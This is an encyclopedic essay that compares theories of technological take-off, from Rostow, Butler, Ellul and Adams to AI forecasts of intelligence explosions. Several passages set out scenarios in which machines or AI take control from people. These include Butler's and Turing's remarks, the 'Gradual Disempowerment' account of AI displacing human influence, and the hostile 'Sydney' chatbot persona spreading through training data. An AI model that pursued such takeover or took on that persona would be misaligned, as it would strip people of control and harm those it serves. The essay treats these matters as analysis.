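# Technological take-off as a transformation of civilisation: earlier accounts and AI take-off compared

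## What a technological take-off is, and how accounts of it can be compared

A technological take-off is a period, short by historical standards, in which new techniques move a society to a much faster pace of change. Economists use the term for the start of sustained industrial growth. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it for a possible transition from machines with roughly human ability to machines with far greater ability. The idea behind both uses is older than the term. In 1829 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle described an age in which machinery shaped people's thinking as well as their work. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving and would one day rule their makers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams tried to find a law governing the growth of human power over nature.

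Each of these is a framing, a selective account of what drives a change, what shape it takes and who can act on it. Two writers can agree on the facts of steam power or computing and still disagree on all three. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely a disagreement of this kind, more about how technology changes over time than about the technology itself.

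### The word in economics and in AI

The economic historian W. W. Rostow brought "take-off" into economics. The survey chapter *Historical growth modelling* traces the term to Rostow's *The Process of Economic Growth* (1952), where it meant a rise in the volume and productivity of investment large enough to bring a sustained rise in real income per head. Rostow then used the term in the titles of a paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The take-off into self-sustained growth* (1955), and a journal article the following year. In that article, reprinted as Rostow (1971), *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, take-off lasts two or three decades, and growth afterwards is "more or less automatic". In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) made take-off the third of five stages and dated Britain's to roughly the two decades after 1783. Rostow wrote that investment might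 rise during take-off from about 5% of national income to 10% or more.

After such a take-off, growth compounds at a fairly steady rate. Individual industries slow down as they age, so a country keeps up its overall rate only by bringing in new ones in time. The autobiographical chapter *Walt Whitman Rostow* describes sustained growth as a race to do this.

Writers on AI kept the word "take-off" but applied it to a different curve. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the process as the passage of an AI from some threshold, often "human-level", to superintelligence capable of controlling the fate of civilisation. In an early glossary definition, from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a "hard takeoff" takes days or hours. In a conference talk, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) suggested it would take perhaps less than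 100 hours, and contrasted it with a "soft" takeoff lasting years, whose beginning and end people might dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three labels in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*: slow for decades or centuries, moderate for months or years, and fast for minutes to days. These labels are inconsistent across sources, since a three-month transition is hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

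The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to measure world output instead. He calls a take-off slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, at under 4% a year, so even Christiano's slow take-off would be far outside modern experience. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds the possibility of "no takeoff", in which AI arrives but economic growth never reaches such rates. The two kinds of measure can also give different results, since machine ability might pass far beyond the human level while factories, laboratories and customers take years to make use of it.

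"Slow" is a misleading word for some of these scenarios. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the forecaster Tom Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Ability is the more useful measure for comparing accounts, because it doesn't assume any particular economic effects. An AI take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether that takes weeks or decades. An intelligence explosion is a take-off driven by AI doing the research that improves AI.

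### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The difference between Rostow's steady growth and the ever faster growth of many AI scenarios can be defined mathematically. Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant. An economy that grows 7.2% every year, for example, doubles about every ten years, whatever its size. Growth is hyperbolic when the doubling time shrinks fast enough for the curve to reach infinity at a finite date. Both quantities in the table start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time.

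| Doubling | Size reached | Constant doubling time (years) | Total years | Halving doubling time (years) | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 4 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3rd | 8 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 10 | 50 | 0.625 | 19.375 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 (about a week) | 19.98 |

The total on the right never passes twenty years, because each doubling takes half of the time still left (10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20). The exponential quantity takes about two centuries to grow a millionfold, while the hyperbolic one takes about ten minutes less than twenty years.

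Didier Sornette and Peter Cauwels do the same calculation in *Financial bubbles* (2014) for a population of two that initially grows at 2% a year, with a growth rate that doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes 69.3. They also warn that a hyperbolic curve can rise more gently than an exponential one for most of its course and overtake it only near the end. A record that stops early is therefore poor evidence for either kind of growth.

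A quantity y grows exponentially when dy/dt = sy, where s is a constant growth rate. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) writes faster-than-exponential growth as dy/dt = sy¹⁺ᴮ, with B greater than zero. The growth rate is then syᴮ, so it rises with y. Starting from y₀, the curve reaches infinity at time y₀⁻ᴮ/(sB), and each doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long as the one before. With B = 1 that factor is one half, as in the table. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is B = 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before and, leaving aside depreciation and random shocks, the whole series lasts a little over three times as long as the first doubling.

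The equation goes back to Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who applied it to world population in 1960. They observed that exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a population. If two groups each grow at 2%, so does their sum. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it. The amount of such contact depends on how many people there are. A positive B means that copying speeds growth more than competition slows it.

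Von Foerster's group fitted the curve to two thousand years of population figures and gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite, evidently as a joke. Roodman, in a plainer version of the argument written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, noted that population had stopped following the curve decades before that date. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

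No physical quantity becomes infinite, so all hyperbolic growth must eventually slow, though the limit differs from case to case. For population, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) proposes that the limit is the length of a human life. The growth time (one divided by the growth rate) has fallen from about 2,800 years in early prehistory to about 64 years, and growth should stop being hyperbolic once the time left before the curve would become infinite is comparable with a lifespan. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, the doubling time of a price cannot fall below the smallest time step of the process. The equivalent for AI is the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless that time falls rapidly towards zero. Some curves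 grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, so "faster than exponential" is a weaker claim than "hyperbolic".

Roodman argues that acceleration is the normal case and that steady growth needs explaining. If every input to production, including technology, grows out of production itself, the equations almost never yield a constant growth rate, and economists get one mainly by assuming it. Yet output per head in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, so growth theory has the most difficulty explaining the period with the best figures.

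### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of take-off tend to treat four claims as one: that technology develops by itself, that it causes social change, that it speeds up, and that it leads to a break in history. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, is an example. As Fisher and Severini read the book, Suleyman infers exponential growth in technology at large from exponential growth in computer hardware, assumes that this will continue indefinitely, and concludes that the result will be almost impossible to control. Chip statistics support only the claim about hardware.

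Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and escapes human direction. Technological determinism is the thesis that technical change causes social change and not the reverse. Reference works often merge the two, as Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a college encyclopedia entry, does in its definition. But a person could believe the first without the second, holding that chips improve on a schedule nobody chooses while courts, schools and families go on much as before. Rostow held nearly the opposite view, that technology has great social effects but politics decides when they begin. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, new industry helps to remake the social and political structure within a decade or two, but in most countries take-off had to wait until a group committed to modernisation gained political power. Rostow's autobiographical chapter ranks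 nationalism at least as high as profit among the motives for modernising.

Acceleration does not require self-moving technology. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more people of genius, whose discoveries everyone can use. If that is right, progress speeds up because there are more people. The forecaster Theodore Modis treats the S-curve, on which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as the natural course of anything that faces competition. His view leaves little room for human choice, yet it implies that growth eventually slows down.

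Someone can predict a break in history without assuming that growth rates will rise. Vinge asked his audience to assume only that computers would keep improving exponentially, with a constant doubling time, for another few decades. The break would come when machines surpassed human creativity. In mathematics, a singularity can mean a point at which a growth curve runs to infinity. Vinge used the word more loosely, for a place where the rules change and prediction becomes harder, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The economist Ronald Lee built a model in 1988 in which population and technology can grow ever faster without reaching a mathematical singularity.

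Some claims about take-off contradict each other. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a forecaster who extends the existing trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast contradicts both the claim that this AI would make the future unpredictable and the claim that it would make progress faster than the trend.

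### Four questions for comparing accounts

Fisher and Severini sort today's camps by their answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether its growth will be exponential, linear or stagnant. These questions suit a dispute about AI, but the one about biology is hardly relevant to Rostow's theory of industrial growth. Comparing his theory with the AI accounts requires questions that apply to both: what drives the change, what shape it has, how it affects the social order, and who can steer it.

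Rostow named new techniques, investment and political will as the drivers of take-off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good named machines that design better machines. In 1993 Vinge added rivalry, reasoning that nobody would pass up the advantage of building superintelligence first.

The shape of a take-off can in principle be measured, but the measurements often fit several curves. Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have argued for years over whether technology is growing exponentially or is in the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

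Accounts that agree on the growth curve may disagree about its social effects. Rostow expected societies to build compound growth into their habits and institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will force decisions, such as what rights digital beings should have, much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. William Ogburn called the delay between a material change and the adjustment of customs and institutions "cultural lag", and the dispute is partly about how much lag a society can survive.

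Whether people can steer a take-off depends heavily on the shape of its growth. Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law regulating the hyperbolic quantity in the table. It has to begin before year eighteen, when the quantity is only ten times its starting size. Under exponential growth there is no such deadline. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was quite possibly beyond rational planning, so he favoured research that raises human intelligence to help people keep up.

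Six positions recur in the literature. They hold that technology follows its own logic and people adapt to it; that history accelerates by a law; that AI will speed up its own improvement; that institutions set the pace of technological revolutions; that a state can plan the transformation; and that the take-off story reflects belief and interest. The claim about belief and interest concerns the people who tell the story, so it could be true together with any of the others. The main texts are these:

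- **1829:** Thomas Carlyle, *Signs of the Times*
- **1863:** Samuel Butler, *Darwin among the Machines*
- **1904 and 1909:** Henry Adams's essays on acceleration in history
- **1922:** William Ogburn, *Social Change*, the source of "cultural lag"
- **1954:** Jacques Ellul, *La Technique*, on the whole set of methods that people choose for efficiency, machines being only one part
- **1956 and 1960:** Rostow on take-off and the stages of growth
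- **1958:** Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, which records von Neumann's remark about an approaching "singularity"
- **1960:** Heinz von Foerster and colleagues on population and infinity
- **1965:** I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- **1977:** Langdon Winner, *Autonomous Technology*; Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of the political implications of technological determinism
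- **1983 and 1993:** Vernor Vinge on the technological singularity
- **1984:** Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker on the social construction of technology, the thesis that social groups and their conflicts decide which designs win
- **2002:** Carlota Perez, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*
- **2005:** Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*
- **2014:** Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
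- **2018:** Paul Christiano, *Takeoff Speeds*
- **2023:** Tom Davidson's model of AI take-off
- **2025:** Forethought on preparing for an intelligence explosion, and Fisher and Severini on the assumptions behind such forecasts
- **2026:** a new posting of Roodman's 2020 paper on the long record of growth

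## The view that technology follows its own logic and people adapt to it

People design, pay for and switch on every machine, so anyone who thinks that technology follows its own logic has to explain how it could escape their control. Writers since the nineteenth century have offered two explanations, neither of which requires machines to have desires. The first is evolution, in which people keep the designs that suit them and drop the others, and over generations this selection takes machinery in a direction nobody chose. The second is the demand for efficiency, which narrows people's choices because anyone who picks a slower method loses out to those who pick a faster one.

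### Machines as a new line of evolution

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, as a letter signed "Cellarius". He compared the lever, which he considered the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day, and noted that animals and plants had changed far more slowly. Butler proposed that machines formed a new kingdom of life and that people were creating their own successors. He developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed its machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so.

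Inventors keep altering machines, and people decide which variants last. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. His example was the pocket watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to carry a watch, clocks might die out as the great reptiles had. Some machine parts survive after their use has gone, like rudimentary organs in animals. In *The Machines*, the last of the novel's three chapters on the subject, an Erewhonian concludes that the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was once a broad foot that kept the hot pipe off the table.

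Butler argued that people also form part of the machines' reproductive system. A steam engine cannot reproduce by itself, but neither can red clover, which needs the bumblebee to pollinate it, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Engineers and factory workers do for machines what the bumblebee does for clover. Machines were already helping to make other machines in 1863, and Butler expected people to encourage this because they profit from it.

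As useful machines spread, people come to depend on them. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so a country that suddenly gave it up would not return to its earlier state. According to the treatise, the effect would be like doubling the population overnight with no more food. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is a better example of this dependence than steam. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimated around 2000 that about two-fifths of the people then alive depended on the fertiliser for their food.

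Control then passes to the machines without a revolt. A train driver can stop the engine at any time, but in practice he stops where other people have decided he should, and he works for food and warmth much as the engine runs on coal and water. The treatise also explains why some people see no harm in machine rule. They argue that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. The change will be so slow that it never offends anyone's pride, and "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Machines will treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they will need servants to feed and repair them.

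The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, expresses horror at this prospect. It expresses fear of the speed at which machines are changing, not of any existing machine. It compares the twenty million years that conscious beings may have existed with what machines have done in the last thousand. It calls for people to destroy the most advanced machines while they are still harmless.

Butler was writing satire, and some of his reasoning is deliberately slippery. In his 1863 letter, he calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if people find this impossible, it proves they are already slaves. But people could not give up farming or clothing either, and few would call that servitude. In *Erewhon*, the country does destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit the parties agree on after several years of arguing over a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow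 and nearly ruin the country.

Only one Erewhonian attempts a serious reply. He calls man a "machinate mammal" whose tools are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If machines are limbs, nobody is losing control to them, though some people own many more limbs than others. The Erewhonian ranks people by horsepower and puts the millionaires at the top. Butler had some sympathy with this side too. He recalled in a preface that he had followed the 1863 letter with a second newspaper article, which took a different view of machines and supplied several pages of the novel.

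Butler's evolutionary argument is weakest at its last step, where he concludes that people will become the servants of machines. People select machines for their usefulness, so the machines that survive should be the ones that serve somebody. Butler therefore needs a further premise, which he supplies only in his remark about cheap food and clothing. The premise is that each buyer considers only what a machine does for him, not the dependence that all the purchases together create.

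The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them at some stage to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's views on intelligent machines, places the remark in a discussion of whether building such machines would be sensible, and of intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. Turing changed the mechanism by having the machines do some of the improving themselves, whereas people do nearly all of it in Butler's story.

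### The demand for efficiency

In *Signs of the Times* (1829), Thomas Carlyle called his era the "Mechanical Age". He wrote about how a society full of machines changes people's habits of mind, but had no theory of how machines develop. He used the word "machinery" for institutions and methods as well as for looms and steamships. In his account, anyone with a truth to tell first had to call a public meeting, appoint committees, issue a prospectus and hold a public dinner. Schools taught by fixed systems that could run "with such intellect as comes to hand", and political reformers expected happiness to come from a well-designed government and paid little attention to character. He wrote that men had grown "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand".

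Carlyle did not think that this process ran by itself. He called the trouble one of opinion, "chains of our own forging" that people could break, and he looked forward to a time when machinery would be an obedient servant. He believed that each person had to begin reform with himself. He noticed that wealth was becoming more concentrated and widening the gap between rich and poor, but he left that question to the economists.

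Karl Marx made it central to his explanation. In February 1858 he wrote the notebook passage now called *The Fragment on Machines*, a title that *Marx against Marx* traces to an Italian translation of 1964. He argued that workers use a hand tool to apply their own skill to the material, but in a factory with an automatic system of machinery, the skill is in the machine. The workers are merely its "conscious linkages", who watch over it and prevent stoppages. In his view, the science used to design the machine acts on them as an alien power.

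Marx also described how factories reach this state. Employers split a craft into small operations, and each operation becomes more mechanical until a machine can replace the worker. Once industry is large enough, firms begin to apply science to production deliberately, and "Invention then becomes a business". Capital drives this process, because owners want to reduce the labour needed to support a worker so that more of the working day yields a surplus for them.

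Machines therefore dominate workers only when an employer owns the machines and the workers live by wages. Marx wrote that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He even expected machinery to undermine capitalism, because it makes wealth depend less and less on the labour time by which capitalism measures value. Under different ownership, the same machines could give everyone free time. He approvingly quoted an 1821 English pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day rather than twelve.

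The French sociologist Jacques Ellul kept much of this description but did not treat capital as the cause. In *La Technique* (1954; published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*), he argued that capitalist and communist countries were developing in the same direction because both had adopted efficiency as their standard. His term "technique" covers the methods people choose by that standard, including opinion polls, filing systems and athletes' training schedules as well as production lines. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, divides the concept into physical technologies, organisational practices and a way of thinking.

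The first trait Ellul attributed to modern technique is that the choice of method becomes automatic. Once people can measure which of two methods does a job better, nobody really decides between them. His example was surgery. When a previously impossible operation becomes possible, surgeons perform it without anyone choosing whether it should exist. A firm that keeps a slower process on principle loses its customers.

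Technique also augments itself. Thousands of people make small improvements without any of them directing the whole, and each improvement creates opportunities and problems that lead to further improvements. *Technique and Control* gives the car as an example. Carmakers' innovations spread to materials science, logistics and precision engineering, while congestion and pollution created demand for more inventions. Ellul's two laws of this growth are that technical progress is irreversible and that it advances by geometric progression. Taken literally, the second law means exponential growth, but he offered no measurements to support it.

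Ellul used "the unity of technique" to mean that people cannot keep technique's good parts and discard the bad, because the parts work together. A police force that wants to catch every criminal gets the best results by keeping records on everyone, and it can then use those records to watch the innocent.

Technique is universal in two senses. It spreads to every country, which makes cultures more alike, and within each country it spreads to every activity, including parenting, sport and entertainment. Ellul used the term "human techniques" for methods of managing people, such as advertising, which fits their wishes to what factories can mass-produce.

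The remaining trait is autonomy. In a later book Ellul wrote that technology "maps its own route". In his view, moral objections do not stop a method that works, and people adjust to it. He pointed to assembly-line workers who report being satisfied, and interpreted psychological studies as showing that they had grown numb. *Technique and Control* gives social media recommendation algorithms as a present-day example. These algorithms adjust to users' behaviour to hold their attention, and they often favour extreme material because it holds attention well.

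Efficiency is always measured against a goal, and Ellul tends to play down the sponsors who set it. A recommendation algorithm maximises viewing time because a company sells advertising, and engineers could give it another target. *Technique and Control* makes a similar point about older inventions. In the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's account of early printing, printers used the press to make a profit, churches to win converts and states to extend their power. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, grew out of the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War.

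He could answer that armies and companies are themselves products of technique, and that rivalry forces their targets on them. But if every organisation counts as part of technique, nobody could ever steer it from outside, and no evidence could disprove the theory. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people have little choice of method where competitors punish inefficiency, and a good deal of choice where they don't, as in a monopoly or a protected trade.

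### Ends that change to suit the means

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) looked for ways in which technology could get out of control without any single force driving it. He observed that the meaning of the word "technology" had broadened. Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts, and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. A word this broad makes it easy to treat thousands of separate things as one agent. Winner described several more specific processes by which technology could get out of control.

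One is drift, in which people introduce many inventions for separate reasons, nobody can foresee how the effects will combine, and society ends up in a condition that no one intended. Commuters who bought cars wanted a quicker journey to work, but together they also produced traffic jams and suburban sprawl.

The technological imperative concerns what a technology needs in order to work. A car is of little use without paved roads, fuel stations, repair shops, insurers and traffic police. People may choose the car freely and then find that they have to rebuild much of their surroundings to suit it. This sense of "imperative" is more exact than the popular idea that people will build whatever they can.

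In reverse adaptation, people adjust their goals to fit the means they already have, instead of looking for means to achieve their goals. For example, a school system may adopt standardised tests to find out whether children are learning, and some years later its teachers and officials define learning as whatever the tests measure. Winner thought that large organisations built around a technology routinely do this. They influence the agencies that regulate them, promote the needs they exist to serve, and look for a new mission when the old one is complete.

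Researchers can look for evidence of reverse adaptation by checking whether an organisation's stated goals shifted towards what a technology does well after the organisation acquired it. There is no comparable test for Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous.

In a later interview with Winner about the book, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann pointed out that technology also limits freedom because most of it already exists. People debate whether to permit new inventions but take cars, power plants and antibiotics for granted, so they debate only a small part of the technology that shapes their lives.

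### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument from competition to AI. In its scenario, firms, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those who refuse fall behind those who don't. This requires neither a plot nor a jump in ability, unlike the sudden seizure of power by machines that much writing about the dangers of AI describes. Each of the argument's six claims has a counterpart in Ellul.

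| Kulveit and colleagues | Ellul |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. | Custom, religion and local community once held technique in check. In modern societies they no longer do. |
| People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and through the systems' need for human work and thought. | Propaganda and advertising shape what people vote for and buy. The system's need for workers leads it to adapt them to itself. |
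| If the systems come to need people less, people lose both kinds of influence. | People lose their influence while the system still needs them. |
| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Better methods strengthen the pursuit of efficiency, whatever it costs in other values. |
| The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. | Techniques form a single system, and a change in one alters the rest. |
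| People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and may not survive. | Most people adapt and live on in comfort, with little freedom. |

The two accounts come closest on the links between systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This solves the problem of poverty but shifts power from citizens to the state, because the government no longer needs their taxes and they now need its payments.

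Ellul and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about what follows from the system's need for workers. Ellul thought this need was why the system remakes people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see it as people's main protection. The history of mechanisation supports Kulveit and colleagues. Labour's share of national income in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century of mechanisation, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most producers have had to employ people and sell to them. States have also depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them.

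In Butler's account, the Erewhonians who were content to live under machines already believed that people would be safe only as long as they remained "in any way profitable to the machines". *Gradual Disempowerment* describes what happens when people are no longer useful in this way. In the milder version, people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have a shrinking part in economic decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become too expensive.

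Some of the mechanisms in the paper would begin to work before AI could do the jobs in question. If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop investing in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes replacement more likely. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

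Culture poses a less familiar problem. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them, which has limited the harm they could do. Ideas that AI systems can store and spread would not need human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example: "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This has done little harm, but it happened without anyone trying to preserve Sydney.

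The argument depends almost entirely on AI replacing people across nearly all kinds of work. The history of machinery cannot settle whether it will, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that no earlier technology has done so. A second weakness concerns how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such scenarios technologically deterministic. He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect to happen. Depositors who think a bank is about to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements and political conflict well before AI had displaced most workers.

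The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation and cultural resistance, and they offer the guaranteed income as an example of how a remedy can backfire. They also propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence. However, they show that resistance could fail but give much less reason to think that it would.

### Those who welcome the process

Accelerationists accept much of this description but draw the opposite conclusion. The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, treated capitalism and technology as one self-reinforcing process that uses human beings and will eventually leave them behind. His essay *Meltdown* (1994) begins with Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" and traces the capture back to the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation together started a commercial "take-off".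 Land portrayed governments and moralists mainly as obstacles to this process, which he did not want slowed. The movement has also claimed older writers as forerunners, and the 2014 anthology *#Accelerate* reprinted both Marx's fragment and Butler's chapters on machines.

Left-wing accelerationists take from Marx the hope that advanced machinery can serve a society after capitalism. Effective accelerationism, which began online in 2022 and became popular in Silicon Valley, firmly supports markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the movement's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, and human wants are infinite. The movement concludes that people should connect intelligence and energy use in a feedback loop that drives both "to infinity". *The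 Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, puts the case in these terms and names Land among its patron saints.

O'Neill and colleagues object most to the faith in markets, which they think would leave twenty-first-century technology under an eighteenth-century economic system. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more precise objection. Markets respond only to wants that people can pay for, and most people get their money by working. If AI does the work, infinite human wants will not keep the economy serving human beings unless people have some other income. Effective accelerationists could reply that, with so much growth, even a small income would buy a great deal. That would answer the worry about poverty, but not the worry that people would lose influence.

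The movement also has trouble explaining why it campaigns against regulation, since there would be no need to if nobody could stop the process. Activists who fight regulation evidently believe, like their opponents, that lawmakers could slow AI down.

### Young systems and old ones

Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied the growth of electric power, accepted that technology can shape society but denied that it does so from the start. He analysed whole technological systems, which include firms, engineers, laws and university courses as well as machines. While a system is young, people with different interests can shape it, and the social construction of technology describes this phase well. As the system gets older and larger, it acquires what Hughes called momentum and comes to shape society more than society shapes it, because investors have money in it, employees have skills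 that are useless elsewhere, and customers have arranged their lives around it.

Hughes set out the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War the company BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. Ammonia is used to make both synthetic fertiliser and explosives, so the wartime government paid for an enormous expansion. After the war BASF had costly plants and a staff of specialists in high-pressure chemistry who needed work. They turned to making methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had spent heavily on synthetic petrol that could not compete with cheap oil. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price and a market.

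Hughes argued that the commitment to high-pressure chemistry helped draw the company into this agreement. The case resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, since the specialists had a means and went looking for an end. But it gives little support to the idea that technology develops by its own logic. Petrol from coal was losing money and would not have survived in an efficient market. It continued because managers wanted to rescue an investment and a government wanted fuel that an enemy could not blockade. After 1945, cheap imported oil ended demand for it in most countries.

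Ellul described technique as autonomous in general, while in Hughes's account autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on a system's age and size. If Hughes is right, anyone who thinks AI is beyond control must explain why such a new technology already has the momentum of an old one.

Jedlička supplies most of the history that explains this. American military spending helped to create the internet, public research money and tax relief supported the technology boom of the 1990s, and fortunes from that boom financed companies such as OpenAI. A few very large corporations now control much of the leading research. Jedlička uses this history to show that people made the decisions at every stage. Borrowing an image from the military historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door and people choose whether to walk through it. According to Hughes's theory, each choice also makes some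 later ones harder to refuse. The companies that sell chatbots already had data centres, customers and lobbyists before the first chatbot went on sale.

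## The view that history accelerates by a law

Ellul wrote that technical progress advances geometrically, but he did not measure it. Half a century earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had looked for a measurement. He hoped that history obeyed a law of motion, as a falling body does, so that historians could calculate where it was going. His method was to find something that had grown, work out the rule of its growth and extend that rule into the future. Later writers used the same method but replaced his coal figures with computer chips and his phases of history with lists of milestones.

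### Adams's coal law

Adams first looked for the pattern of history in the lives of great men and then in economics, and by the 1890s he wanted to measure it in physical energy, according to Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor*. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 he sat for hours beside the dynamos, machines that turn motion into electricity. That November he wrote to his friend John Hay that the period then beginning would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up its speed.

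Adams set out his law in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a late chapter of his autobiography. He chose coal as his unit because nineteenth-century society judged its progress by coal output. He wrote that world output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". This measured the power people got from coal rather than the tonnage they mined, and a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings would multiply power by 64, so tonnage had to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Modern reconstructions put the rise in tonnage at about sixteenfold, so Adams was roughly right about the past. He also checked his rate against the steamships of 1905, in which a passenger could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

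A constant ten-year doubling is only exponential growth. Adams based his law of all history on less than a century of data. The doubling time shrinks in his account because he assumed a longer one for earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, remarking that "theory may assume what it likes". To save trouble, he applied the same rate back to 1400 and left statisticians to correct it. He thought progress before 1400 was almost too slight to measure.

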